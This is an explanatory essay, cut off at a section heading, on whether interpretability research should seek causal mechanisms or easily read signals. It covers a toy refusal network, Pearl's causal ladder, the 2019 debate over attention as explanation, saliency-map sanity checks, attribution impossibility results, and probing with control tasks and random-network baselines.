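# Should interpretability look for causal mechanisms or for signals that are easy to read?

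## What separates a readable signal from a mechanism?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. The field exists because engineers do not specify a modern network's behaviour in advance. They choose a training procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs are good enough, and the result is a system they can run and test but mostly cannot explain.

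A readable signal is something that researchers can easily observe in or from a network and offer as evidence about its behaviour. For example, they can display which earlier words a language model drew on for the next one, train a small classifier on its internal numbers, or, with recent models, read the reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. A mechanism is the set of parts in the network, with the causal relations among them, that together produce the behaviour. A signal can follow a behaviour closely without playing any part in producing it, and interpretability researchers disagree about how much that matters.

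### Inside a network

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the new list on. The list a layer computes for a given input is its activation, and each entry is a neuron or unit. Most readable signals come from activations because these change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

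Almost all current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, set out the standard picture. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each token position. Every component takes this vector as its input and adds its own output back to it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, one layer does the following at each position:

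new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the vector at any depth equals the original input vector plus everything the components have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can ask how much each component contributed, and they may be tempted to credit a behaviour to a few components.

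Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head compares that position's vector with the vectors at earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and adds information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a much longer one, applies a non-linear function and projects the result back. Barez and colleagues describe the heads as mainly routing information and the MLPs as often transforming it or retrieving facts, though the division is not strict.

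Induction heads are an example of a mechanism in a transformer. After the text "ABABA", a trained model will predict "B", and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) explains this prediction with induction heads, a set of attention heads that work together. Some find an earlier "A", others draw on the token that came after it, and the model predicts that token again. Researchers use the term "circuit" for a subset of components and connections that they hold responsible for one behaviour, as in this case. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that even this well-known circuit is only part of a causal story, since a full account would also have to explain how the model recognises that the text is a repeating pattern and how the heads' work leads to the final prediction.

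Researchers can record a network's activations as it runs, which leaves the computation unchanged, or they can intervene by replacing activations partway through and observing the resulting output. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes an intervention that resembles copying and pasting, in which researchers record activations while a model processes one prompt and insert them while it processes another. Neuroscientists can rarely intervene this cleanly in a brain, but someone who has a network's weights can do it with a few lines of code.

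### A network with two hidden units

A small network shows how observation and intervention can lead to different conclusions. It has two binary inputs. Input a is 1 if a message asks for help with something dangerous, and input b is 1 if the message mentions a weapon. Each input is 1 in half of all messages, and the two match in 90%. The hidden layer has two units, h1 = a and h2 = b. The output is y = h1, where y = 1 means that the network refuses the request.

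That is the entire mechanism: a sets h1, and h1 sets y. Nothing later in the network depends on h2.

| a | b | Share of messages | h1 | h2 | y | y with h2 flipped | y with h1 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose an analyst does not know these equations and wonders whether the network refuses because of weapon words. She trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations, to read b from h2. The probe is right every time, so b is said to be decodable from h2. She may also notice that h2 matches the refusals on 90% of messages. Both observations are correct, but neither shows that the network refuses because it detects weapons in h2. When she flips h2, the output stays the same in every row of the table, because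 the network computes b but does not use it.

Confounding is harder to catch than an unused variable, which one experiment exposes. If the analyst instead probes h1 for b, her best rule is to guess that b equals h1, which is right on 90% of messages. When she flips h1, the output flips every time. When she takes the value of h1 from a message with b = 1 and inserts it while the network processes a message with b = 0, the network refuses in nine cases out of ten, and the tenth looks like noise. Someone could publish these results as evidence that the network refuses because of b. That claim would be false, because h1 holds a, which sets the output and is correlated with b in these messages.

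Only the bottom two rows of the table can show this, because they contain the messages where a and b differ. On those messages, "the output follows a" and "the output follows b" predict opposite results, and the output follows a both times. The two hypotheses make identical predictions on the other 90% of messages, so collecting more of those would not help. If a and b agreed on every message in the data, the analyst would have to write messages where they differ. Her intervention on h1 showed that h1 affects the output, but not what h1 represents.

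All of this is harder in real networks, which have thousands of units per layer, may spread a property across many of them, and come with no list of candidate variables. An analyst who has thought of b but never of a has no reason to look for messages where the two differ.

### Pearl's three rungs

The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes the difference between the analyst's two kinds of evidence in general terms. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he sorts causal questions into a hierarchy of three levels, which many researchers now call the rungs of a ladder.

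Association, the lowest rung, covers what one can learn by observing. It is typically written as P(y | x), the probability of y given that one has observed x. In Pearl's example, customers at a shop who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. In the toy network, P(y = 1 | h2 = 1) is 0.9, which means the network refuses 90% of the messages for which h2 is on.

Intervention comes next, written P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when someone sets x by hand. A shop cannot predict from sales records alone what will happen if it doubles its prices, because customers will react to the new price, and past price rises happened under other circumstances. For the toy network, P(y = 1 | do(h2 = 1)) is 0.5. Forcing h2 on has no effect, so the network refuses as often as a is 1, which is half the time. The gap between 0.9 and 0.5 comes entirely from confounding.

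Counterfactuals are at the top, and they concern a particular case that has already happened. Did the aspirin stop this headache? Would the network still have refused this message if h1 had been 0? An average over many cases may not be enough to answer such a question, as a small change to the toy network shows. Suppose the output is 1 exactly when h1 and h2 differ. Setting h2 to either 1 or 0 for all messages gives 50% refusals, so the average effect of h2 is zero, even though flipping h2 flips the output for every message.

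According to Pearl, evidence from a higher rung can answer questions lower down, and the reverse does not hold, however much data one collects. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) words the rule with a useful qualification, that a higher query cannot "in general" be reduced to a lower one. There are exceptions when one brings causal assumptions along. If the analyst already knew that a was the only confounder, she could look at messages with a = 1 and a = 0 separately and average the results by how common each is:

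P(y = 1 | do(h2 = 1)) = P(y = 1 | h2 = 1, a = 1) × 0.5 + P(y = 1 | h2 = 1, a = 0) × 0.5 = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

This gives the right answer without intervening on the network. But knowing to adjust for a required information from outside the data, and the second term again relies on the rare messages where a and b differ.

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to a language model that refuses some harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer. She may not say that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer could hold some other concept that affects both the activations and refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, she may say that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions she tested. This does not show that she has found *the*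 refusal mechanism, or guarantee that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). A finding reported in Quanta Magazine illustrates the first caution. Even with strong evidence that a concept sits in one part of a model, researchers can sometimes change the model's knowledge of it by altering a different part.

In this example, the counterfactual question is which change to the activations would have produced a refusal on one particular prompt that got through. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without what they call controlled supervision. That seems too strong as a general claim. Pearl places counterfactuals out of an experimenter's reach because nobody can give a patient a drug, then go back and withhold it. Researchers can do nearly that with a network by running the same prompt again, with the same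 random choices, and changing one activation. The difficulty returns when the counterfactual concerns a concept, as in "would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" Someone then has to decide which activations make up that recognition and which to hold fixed, and rerunning the network does not settle either choice.

To measure how often published claims go further than their methods, Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers. They assigned each of 185 claims a rung for its method and a rung for its wording, and the wording stood higher in 53.5% of cases. The gap was most common in papers on circuits and least common in applied papers. The figure should be read with caution, because language models did most of the annotation and agreed with one another only moderately. The coding also treats "encodes" and "represents" as claims on the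 counterfactual rung, although many researchers write "encodes" when they mean only "is decodable from". When the team recoded claims whose gap rested on conventional phrasing alone, the share fell to 47%. They explicitly warn against citing the result as a sign that the findings themselves are unreliable. It is better evidence that a reader who takes the wording of these papers at face value will believe more than the experiments support about half the time.

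### The streetlight effect

Interpretability is open to the charge of studying whatever is easiest to observe. Social scientists have named this research bias after an old joke since at least the 1960s. In the joke, a drunk man loses his keys in a park but searches for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

In the toy network, b is easy to label because a keyword search can check a million messages for weapon words overnight. But deciding whether a message asks for something dangerous takes human judgement. So an analyst has labels for b, trains a probe on them and finds b. The unit h1 is no harder to read than h2, but she has no labels for what it contains.

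Real networks provide a similar example. For years researchers looked for class-selective neurons, which respond strongly to one class of input and weakly to the rest, because they are easy to interpret. Meta AI (2020) described a technique for controlling how class-selective a network's neurons are, and reported that networks could work well when most of their neurons were not selective. The easily interpretable neurons could even make a network perform worse and leave it more vulnerable to random distortions of its input. This result covers only single neurons that match single classes, and more recent methods look for other units. Still, it is direct evidence that a signal can be easy to read without being important to the computation, and that making a network easier to read can occasionally make it work less well.

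Barez and colleagues observe that most interpretability work concentrates on concepts people readily understand, and that concepts that matter to a model's computation but match no human category remain underexplored. A method that scores its results by how well a person can describe them will tend to miss these concepts.

There is a respectable case for starting with readable signals. Noam Chomsky has told the same joke to describe how science works in general: it looks where the light is because it has no other choice. Researchers can't study a variable until they can detect it, and they can often use a readable signal to decide where to intervene. The toy analyst's probe on h2 was a reasonable first step, but it would have been a mistake for her to stop there. Whether researchers do stop there depends a good deal on what they think the work is for.

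### Two meanings of "mechanistic"

Much of this research goes by the name "mechanistic interpretability", a term Saphra and Wiegreffe trace to Chris Olah. He first used it publicly in 2020, in a series of articles on circuits in image-recognition networks. At the time, most interpretability work on images produced saliency maps, which score each pixel by how much it supposedly mattered to the output, and doubts about those maps were growing. Olah wanted a term to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps. A year later, he and his colleagues compared circuit analysis to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code.

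Saphra and Wiegreffe define mechanistic research, in the narrow technical sense, as research that discovers causal mechanisms explaining all or part of how a network gets from input to output, at the level of its intermediate representations. This definition excludes both correlations between a feature and certain inputs and tests that look only at inputs and outputs. Some researchers would also require a complete causal path from input to output, a standard that most early work on circuits would fail.

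The loose sense covers any research that describes a model's internals. Saphra and Wiegreffe found this usage widespread by 2024, and noted that work under the label rarely referred to causality. They also describe two cultural senses, in which "mechanistic" means either work by a particular community with roots in AI safety or all interpretability research. By then that community had started using saliency methods again, so the word no longer excluded what Olah had coined it to exclude. The word is still ambiguous. Barez and colleagues first call an analysis mechanistic only if it both engages with internals and makes causal claims based on interventions, but their boxed definition a few pages later requires only examining a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour.

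The distinction between the two senses matters because they don't carry the same weight as evidence. Training a probe on h2 is mechanistic in the loose sense but not in the narrow one, and for the toy network it points to the wrong unit. Philosophers have more demanding accounts of what a mechanism is, but the causal requirement is enough to separate the two cases here.

### What the research is for

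A readable signal can still be useful. If a company runs the toy network and wants to know which messages mention weapons, reading h2 answers that perfectly, and the company doesn't need to know the mechanism behind refusals. If it wants to forecast refusals, reading h2 works on 90% of messages, which may be enough. But suppose hunters and crime novelists start using the network, and a and b now agree on only half of the messages. The forecast is then no better than a coin toss, although nothing inside the network has changed. Researchers call this a distribution shift, meaning that the inputs on which people rely on a finding differ from those used to establish it. If the company wants the network to refuse more often, h2 doesn't help under any distribution.

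AI safety researchers have all these purposes, and they have drawn different conclusions. Barez and colleagues describe one camp that prioritises practical tools, such as those for monitoring a model or steering its behaviour, without waiting for a complete account of how the model works. Another camp insists on complete causal understanding, even if it takes great resources. Joshi and colleagues object to the practical camp that success on a test task is informative only to the extent that it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the same test but fail later. The practical camp can answer that full explanations of large models take a lot of resources and are so far incomplete, while models already in use need monitoring now.

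The empirical part of the dispute is therefore how often the signals researchers actually rely on turn out like h2, or like b read from h1, and how well interventions can catch the error. The practical part is whether, given the answers, research should aim at mechanisms or at signals that work well enough for a stated purpose.

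## Do attention maps and saliency maps show why a network gave its answer?

Attention weights are probably the easiest signal to read from a language model. The network already computes them, and a researcher can shade each word of a text by its weight to make a picture anyone can follow. In the late 2010s, many papers on language processing offered such pictures as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, wrote that as far as they knew, nobody had formally tested the assumption behind them, that the highlighted words are responsible for the output.

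### How a network computes an attention weight

In a transformer, an attention head computes a query vector q from the current position and a key vector k from every position it can draw on. The score of position t is the match between the two, where m is the number of entries in q:

s_t = (q · k_t) / √m

A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

α_t = exp(s_t) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The exponential makes every weight positive and exaggerates differences. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The head then computes a value vector v_t from each position and adds these up in proportion to the weights:

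output = Σ_t α_t v_t

An attention map shows the attention weights (α) but not the value vectors (v) that they multiply. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a comma whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a name whose value vector has length 10. The comma contributes a vector of length 0.09 to the head's output, and the name contributes one of length 1. The map shades the comma nine times as dark as the name, although the name's contribution is about eleven times as large.

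A large contribution can also go unused. If no later layer depends on the direction that a head adds to the residual stream, the head is like h2 in the toy network, and its weights can't affect the answer however large they are.

After the first layer, the vector at the position of "Paris" already contains information that earlier heads moved there from other words. A high attention weight on that position means that the head drew on that vector, but it doesn't show which words the information came from.

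### The dispute of 2019

The researchers who argued over attention in 2019 mostly studied a simpler kind of network than the transformer. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and updates an internal state as it goes. A bidirectional LSTM does this in both directions, which gives a state h_t for each word that may depend on the whole text. One attention layer averages the states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. For a yes-or-no task the prediction is

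ŷ = σ(θ · Σ_t α_t h_t) = σ(Σ_t α_t r_t), where r_t = θ · h_t

Here θ is a vector of learned weights and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. In the right-hand form, each state has its own score r_t, and the prediction depends on the average of these scores, weighted by attention. If all the scores are about equal, any set of attention weights gives about the same prediction. An LSTM can easily make the scores similar by spreading the evidence from one informative word across the states of neighbouring words.

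Jain and Wallace trained such networks on film reviews, news, hospital discharge notes, question answering and other tasks. They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others, one based on how far deleting each word moved the prediction and one based on gradients (explained below). They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between attention and gradients ran from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the task and class. It rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 when they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that handles each word separately, so the LSTM's mixing of information between words probably accounts for much of the disagreement.

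They also intervened on the weights. They first shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times, holding the states fixed, and recorded the median change in the prediction. The change was tiny in many texts, even when one word had originally had a large weight. In one negative review, the map highlighted "waste" and the network predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling changed this by a median of 0.006. They then searched for adversarial weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between the weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.69, and often found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. In the negative review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" and get effectively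 the same prediction.

In one exception, shuffling the weights changed the network's prediction a lot when it had found signs of diabetes in a discharge note. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these notes reveal the diagnosis, which would mean that a few states in the formula have much higher scores than the rest.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test of attention. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the states entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of which words those states came from. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and checked whether the network still chose the same class out of five or ten. Zeroing the highest weight usually changed the output more than zeroing a random one, but in the vast majority of texts it did not change the decision.

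They then removed items in order until the decision flipped, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. For comparison, they also ranked the items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In ten of the 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient ranking flipped the decision sooner on more than half of the texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient ranking was faster outnumbered those where attention was faster by at least 1.6 to 1. In networks without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention weights are noisy predictors of importance. This is arguably the most durable finding of the dispute, because they intervened on what the map displays and compared it with an alternative. It covers only text classification and the last attention layer.

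Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but criticized the adversarial test. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the part of the network that computes them, then chosen new weights separately for each text. The average film review in the data has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 numbers to match a single prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter were not surprised that it succeeded. They also argued that attention offers one possible explanation among others, so finding another does not make it false.

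Their replacement test was to train a whole second network, with one set of parameters for all texts, to match the predictions of the original while keeping its attention away:

loss = distance between predictions − λ × distance between attention weights

On all four datasets they tested, they trained such a network, an adversary that predicted about as well as the original although its attention diverged from the original's by more than 0.4 on average. But for the same loss of accuracy in matching the original's predictions, the attention could move much less than in the text-by-text search, so that search had exaggerated how freely one can manipulate the weights.

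They also forced the LSTM to weight all words equally, to test whether it needed attention, and used the learned weights to guide a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a network finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned attention | LSTM, equal weights | Word-by-word network, equal weights | Word-by-word network, LSTM's weights | Word-by-word network, adversary's weights |
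|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes notes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia notes | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Film reviews, single sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

On two news datasets, replacing the learned attention weights with equal ones lowered the score by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded both datasets because a map of the learned weights can't explain much if the network performs almost as well without them. This rule is useful, but it also removes some of the evidence against attention as an explanation.

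The guide experiment shows that learned weights pick out words that help with the task, so they are not arbitrary, but it doesn't show whether the LSTM's own prediction depends on those words. An adversary's LSTM may have moved the evidence from "waste" into the state at "was" and then given that state a high weight. That map would be useless to a network that reads words one by one, but it would still accurately show which states the adversary uses. The evidence is also weaker because the adversaries in this comparison were fairly extreme, with divergences of 0.58 to 0.65.

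Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that a second network with different attention is little evidence of whether the first network's map is accurate. Their objection is weaker against the shuffling experiment. If shuffling the weights over fixed states doesn't change the prediction, then the placement of the weights made no difference to the prediction on that text, however the network computed them. Wiegreffe and Pinter grant that anyone looking for the one faithful account of how inputs lead to outputs should be wary of attention. They defend its use as a plausible account, one that makes sense to a reader but doesn't necessarily describe the computation.

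Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, found the opposite failure, where the weights matter a great deal but the highlighted words don't. They added four filler tokens, A, B, C and D, to every film review in a dataset, and trained a network to classify the reviews while attending only to the filler and the first five words. The filler carries no information about the review. Yet when the network summed the weighted vectors, it gave 68% of its attention to A on positive reviews and 93% to B, C and D on negative ones. It had computed the answer while choosing the weights, using a query based on the whole review, and its choice of filler encoded that answer. Someone who intervened on these weights would see the prediction change, and could wrongly conclude that the letter A matters to the sentiment of a review.

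### Attention patterns in current research

By 2026 Barez and colleagues were treating the dispute as part of the field's history. Researchers who study circuits now use attention patterns mainly to decide what to investigate. For example, when a text repeats itself, induction heads put most of their attention weight on the token they are about to copy, so a researcher can pick out candidate induction heads among hundreds of heads from this pattern alone.

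She then has to test whether a candidate head matters. A common check is to remove the head's output and see whether the model still predicts the repetition (ablation). She can also replace the output with the head's output on a text without repetition (activation patching). To test the attention pattern itself, she can swap in only the attention weights from the other text and keep the original value vectors. Barez and colleagues likewise treat finding a circuit and verifying it causally as separate steps. A pattern that fails these checks may still be useful for predicting behaviour, but not for explaining the mechanism.

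Some researchers try to make the maps more trustworthy. Barez and colleagues list attention-sparse training among the methods for building networks that are easier to interpret, and Jain and Wallace had already recommended attention that selects a few inputs and excludes the rest. The experiment with the filler tokens gives reason for caution, because a network can encode its answer in which inputs it selects.

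### Saliency maps as derivatives

A saliency map begins at the output. If S(x) is the score that an image classifier gives to a class for an image x, the simplest map assigns each pixel i the derivative of that score:

saliency of pixel i = ∂S/∂x_i

A gradient saliency map uses the derivative of the network's output score with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the score changes as that pixel gets brighter while all the others stay the same. Unlike an attention weight, this derivative reflects all the network's computation between the pixel and the output. For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the derivatives are w₁ and w₂, which describe the model completely.

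For a deep network the derivative is reliable only for very small changes. Take f(x) = min(x, 1) at x = 2. The derivative is 0, although setting x to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0. Integrated Gradients is a method that repairs this by choosing a baseline b, such as a black image, and averaging the derivative along the straight line from b to x:

attribution of pixel i = (x_i − b_i) × average of ∂S/∂x_i along the line

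In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the difference between the outputs at 2 and 0.

### The randomisation test

Researchers had often judged saliency methods by how convincing the maps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that does not rely on that judgement. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map after each step. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same cannot depend on what was learned. They ran the test on a large photo classifier and on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

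| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the class score | Map changes (pass) |
| GradCAM | Gradients at the last convolutional layer, as a coarse heat map | Map changes (pass) |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, discarding negative values on the way back through the network | Map stays the same (fail) |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Map stays the same (fail) |
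| Gradient × input | Derivative multiplied by the pixel's value | Outline stays, signs become random (mixed) |
| Integrated Gradients | Averaged derivative multiplied by the distance from the baseline | Outline stays, signs become random (mixed) |

The results are mixed because both of those methods multiply by the input, so the bird in the photo stays visible in the map even when the other factor is noise. A person who sees it may conclude that the network recognised a bird. Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures very similar to some saliency maps.

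In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network has not learned what makes a picture a zero, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. The gradient maps did change substantially, as did those of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

The case against guided backpropagation is less certain than the table suggests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the data. When a single object fills the picture, a map of what the network uses and a map of the edges may look much alike. The paper therefore used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object, and their maps clearly differed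 from those for a random network. Failing the original test is still good evidence that a method was insensitive to the network on those images, but it doesn't show that the method fails on every task.

Passing the test shows even less, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong about the trained network. Some researchers overlook this. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to its own image classifier, finds little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but the result only shows that the maps depend on the weights. The same limit applies wherever researchers use random networks as a control.

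### What attributions cannot tell apart

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores of all the inputs add up to the model's output at x minus its average output on the baseline. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's contribution over many combinations of the other inputs.

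Completeness sounds like a virtue, but three models with one input show what is wrong with it. All three give 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the example x = 2:

- f(x) = min(x, 1), which is flat around x = 2
- g(x) = x/2, which rises there
- h(x) = 2x up to x = 1 and 3 − x beyond it, which falls there

Any complete method must give x the same attribution, 1, in each case, so a user can't learn from the attribution whether raising x would raise the output.

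The theorem generalises this. Suppose a user sees only the attribution and has a rule for deciding whether the model's output rises or falls with some input near x. The rule's chance of being right on the rising model it handles worst and its chance of being right on the falling model it handles worst add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours near x.

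The proof assumes that the input can vary within some interval around x and that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near x with freely chosen straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do that, but linear models can't, which is why attributions are correct for them. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which is neither complete nor tied to a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient does detect whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes.

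A worst-case theorem leaves open whether attribution methods usually work better on trained networks. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They varied one input at a time within 10% of its range and compared the real effect with the effect the attributions suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image test is perhaps a little unfair, because the team treated single pixels as the inputs and most people read a saliency map by regions.

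People do rely on such scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers took SHAP-style values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. That inference is not valid in general, although its conclusion may be right in a particular case.

Their alternative is to intervene on the input by changing it and running the model again, many times. This can establish what the output depends on, but not which parts of the network are responsible. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing the pixel values of a ten-pixel watermark by 5% changes the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs will detect such an effect more than 90% of the time and never report one that isn't there. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

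## What does a successful probe show?

Probes are the most common tool for studying what a network computes between input and output. Barez and colleagues place the heyday of probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers found many grammatical and other properties that they could decode from language models. Much of the later research on probes concerns how much those results reveal about the models.

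### How researchers train a probe

Suppose the property is part of speech (noun, verb and so on). The researcher runs a finished language model over sentences that linguists have already tagged and records the activation h of each word at one layer. She then trains a classifier on these vectors while the language model itself stays fixed:

probabilities of the tags = softmax(Wh + c)

Training adjusts only W, which has one row per tag, and c. She tests the probe on sentences that it has not seen.

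For a yes-or-no property, W is a single vector w, and the probe predicts yes when w · h + c is above zero. It measures how far an activation lies along one direction, which researchers can remove from the activation or add to it. Some researchers use a small MLP as the probe instead, because a network might store a property in a form that no single direction captures.

High accuracy on new sentences shows only that the label can be decoded from h, and the probe itself may have done much of the computation needed to extract it.

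### When the probe learns the task itself

Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe that can recognise a word from its activation could therefore memorise each word's part-of-speech tag, and the grammatical knowledge would then be in the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this memorisation. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Because the language model can't have learned these random tags, a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

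selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018 built from LSTMs. The figures are percentages for its first layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP is 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real tags, but it memorises random tags almost as well as it predicts real ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular way to keep probes simple, but it did not make this MLP more selective. On a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a large MLP scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

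This also complicates comparisons between layers. Earlier studies had found that probes tag words more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same (97.2% against 96.6%), but their linear probe was more selective on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that because the first layer is closer to the input, a probe can identify words there more easily and rely on memorised tags. If so, the 0.6-point difference in accuracy doesn't show that the first layer represents grammar better.

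Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one in the same way for its part-of-speech data. But the method detects only one kind of shortcut, memorising a label for each word, and researchers haven't agreed on how much selectivity is enough. A selective probe can also read something that the network never uses, like h2 in the toy network.

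### Probes on random networks

Another control is to train the same probe on an untrained network. When Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's basic word vectors through an untrained LSTM, a linear probe got 96.3% of the tags right. Without that comparison, the probe's 97.2% accuracy on ELMo itself would look like much stronger evidence of what ELMo learned from context.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that results of this kind affect most interpretability methods. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations. A scan contains so many spots that some will pass a significance test by chance unless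 the analyst corrects for the number of tests.

Méloux and colleagues replaced the weights of BERT, a language model from 2018, with random numbers. A probe on its activations still predicted better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive. They therefore recommend comparing a trained network with B random ones and computing

p = (1 + number of random networks on which the probe does at least as well) / (B + 1)

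With 1,000 sentences and 20 random networks, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but they did not differ significantly from probes on the random networks on any layer. For part of speech, only probes on the middle layers differed significantly from those on the random networks. A third test probed a small language model, Pythia-160m, for the latitude and longitude of places. The random versions kept only the trained model's word vectors, and the trained model's last layers did clearly better than these versions.

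The sentiment result is weaker evidence than it may sound, because the test could easily miss a real difference. With 20 random networks, the p-value can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048, and it rises to 0.095 if just one random network matches the trained one. The later layers did show an upward trend.

The comparison with the salmon is also a little misleading. The salmon's brain held no information about the photographs, and a standard correction makes the result disappear. A random network's activations do hold information about the text, because random weights still turn different words into different vectors. The probe learns from its labels which of these vectors go with good reviews. This result is not a statistical fluke, so more data would not make it go away. It rules out the claim that training put the information there. As with saliency maps, passing the test shows only that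 training made a difference.

### When the probe reads a correlate

A probe for one grammatical property may be reading another, as when the toy analyst read b from h1. In "the boy with the keys locks the door", the verb agrees with "boy", but the noun just before the verb is "keys". If the two nouns mostly agree in number in the training sentences, a probe for the subject's number may partly be reading the other noun's.

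In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by discarding sentences from the data for the probes they used to judge interventions, until the two numbers were statistically independent. As with a and b in the toy network, this works only for correlates the researcher has thought of.

### Properties that a network encodes but does not need

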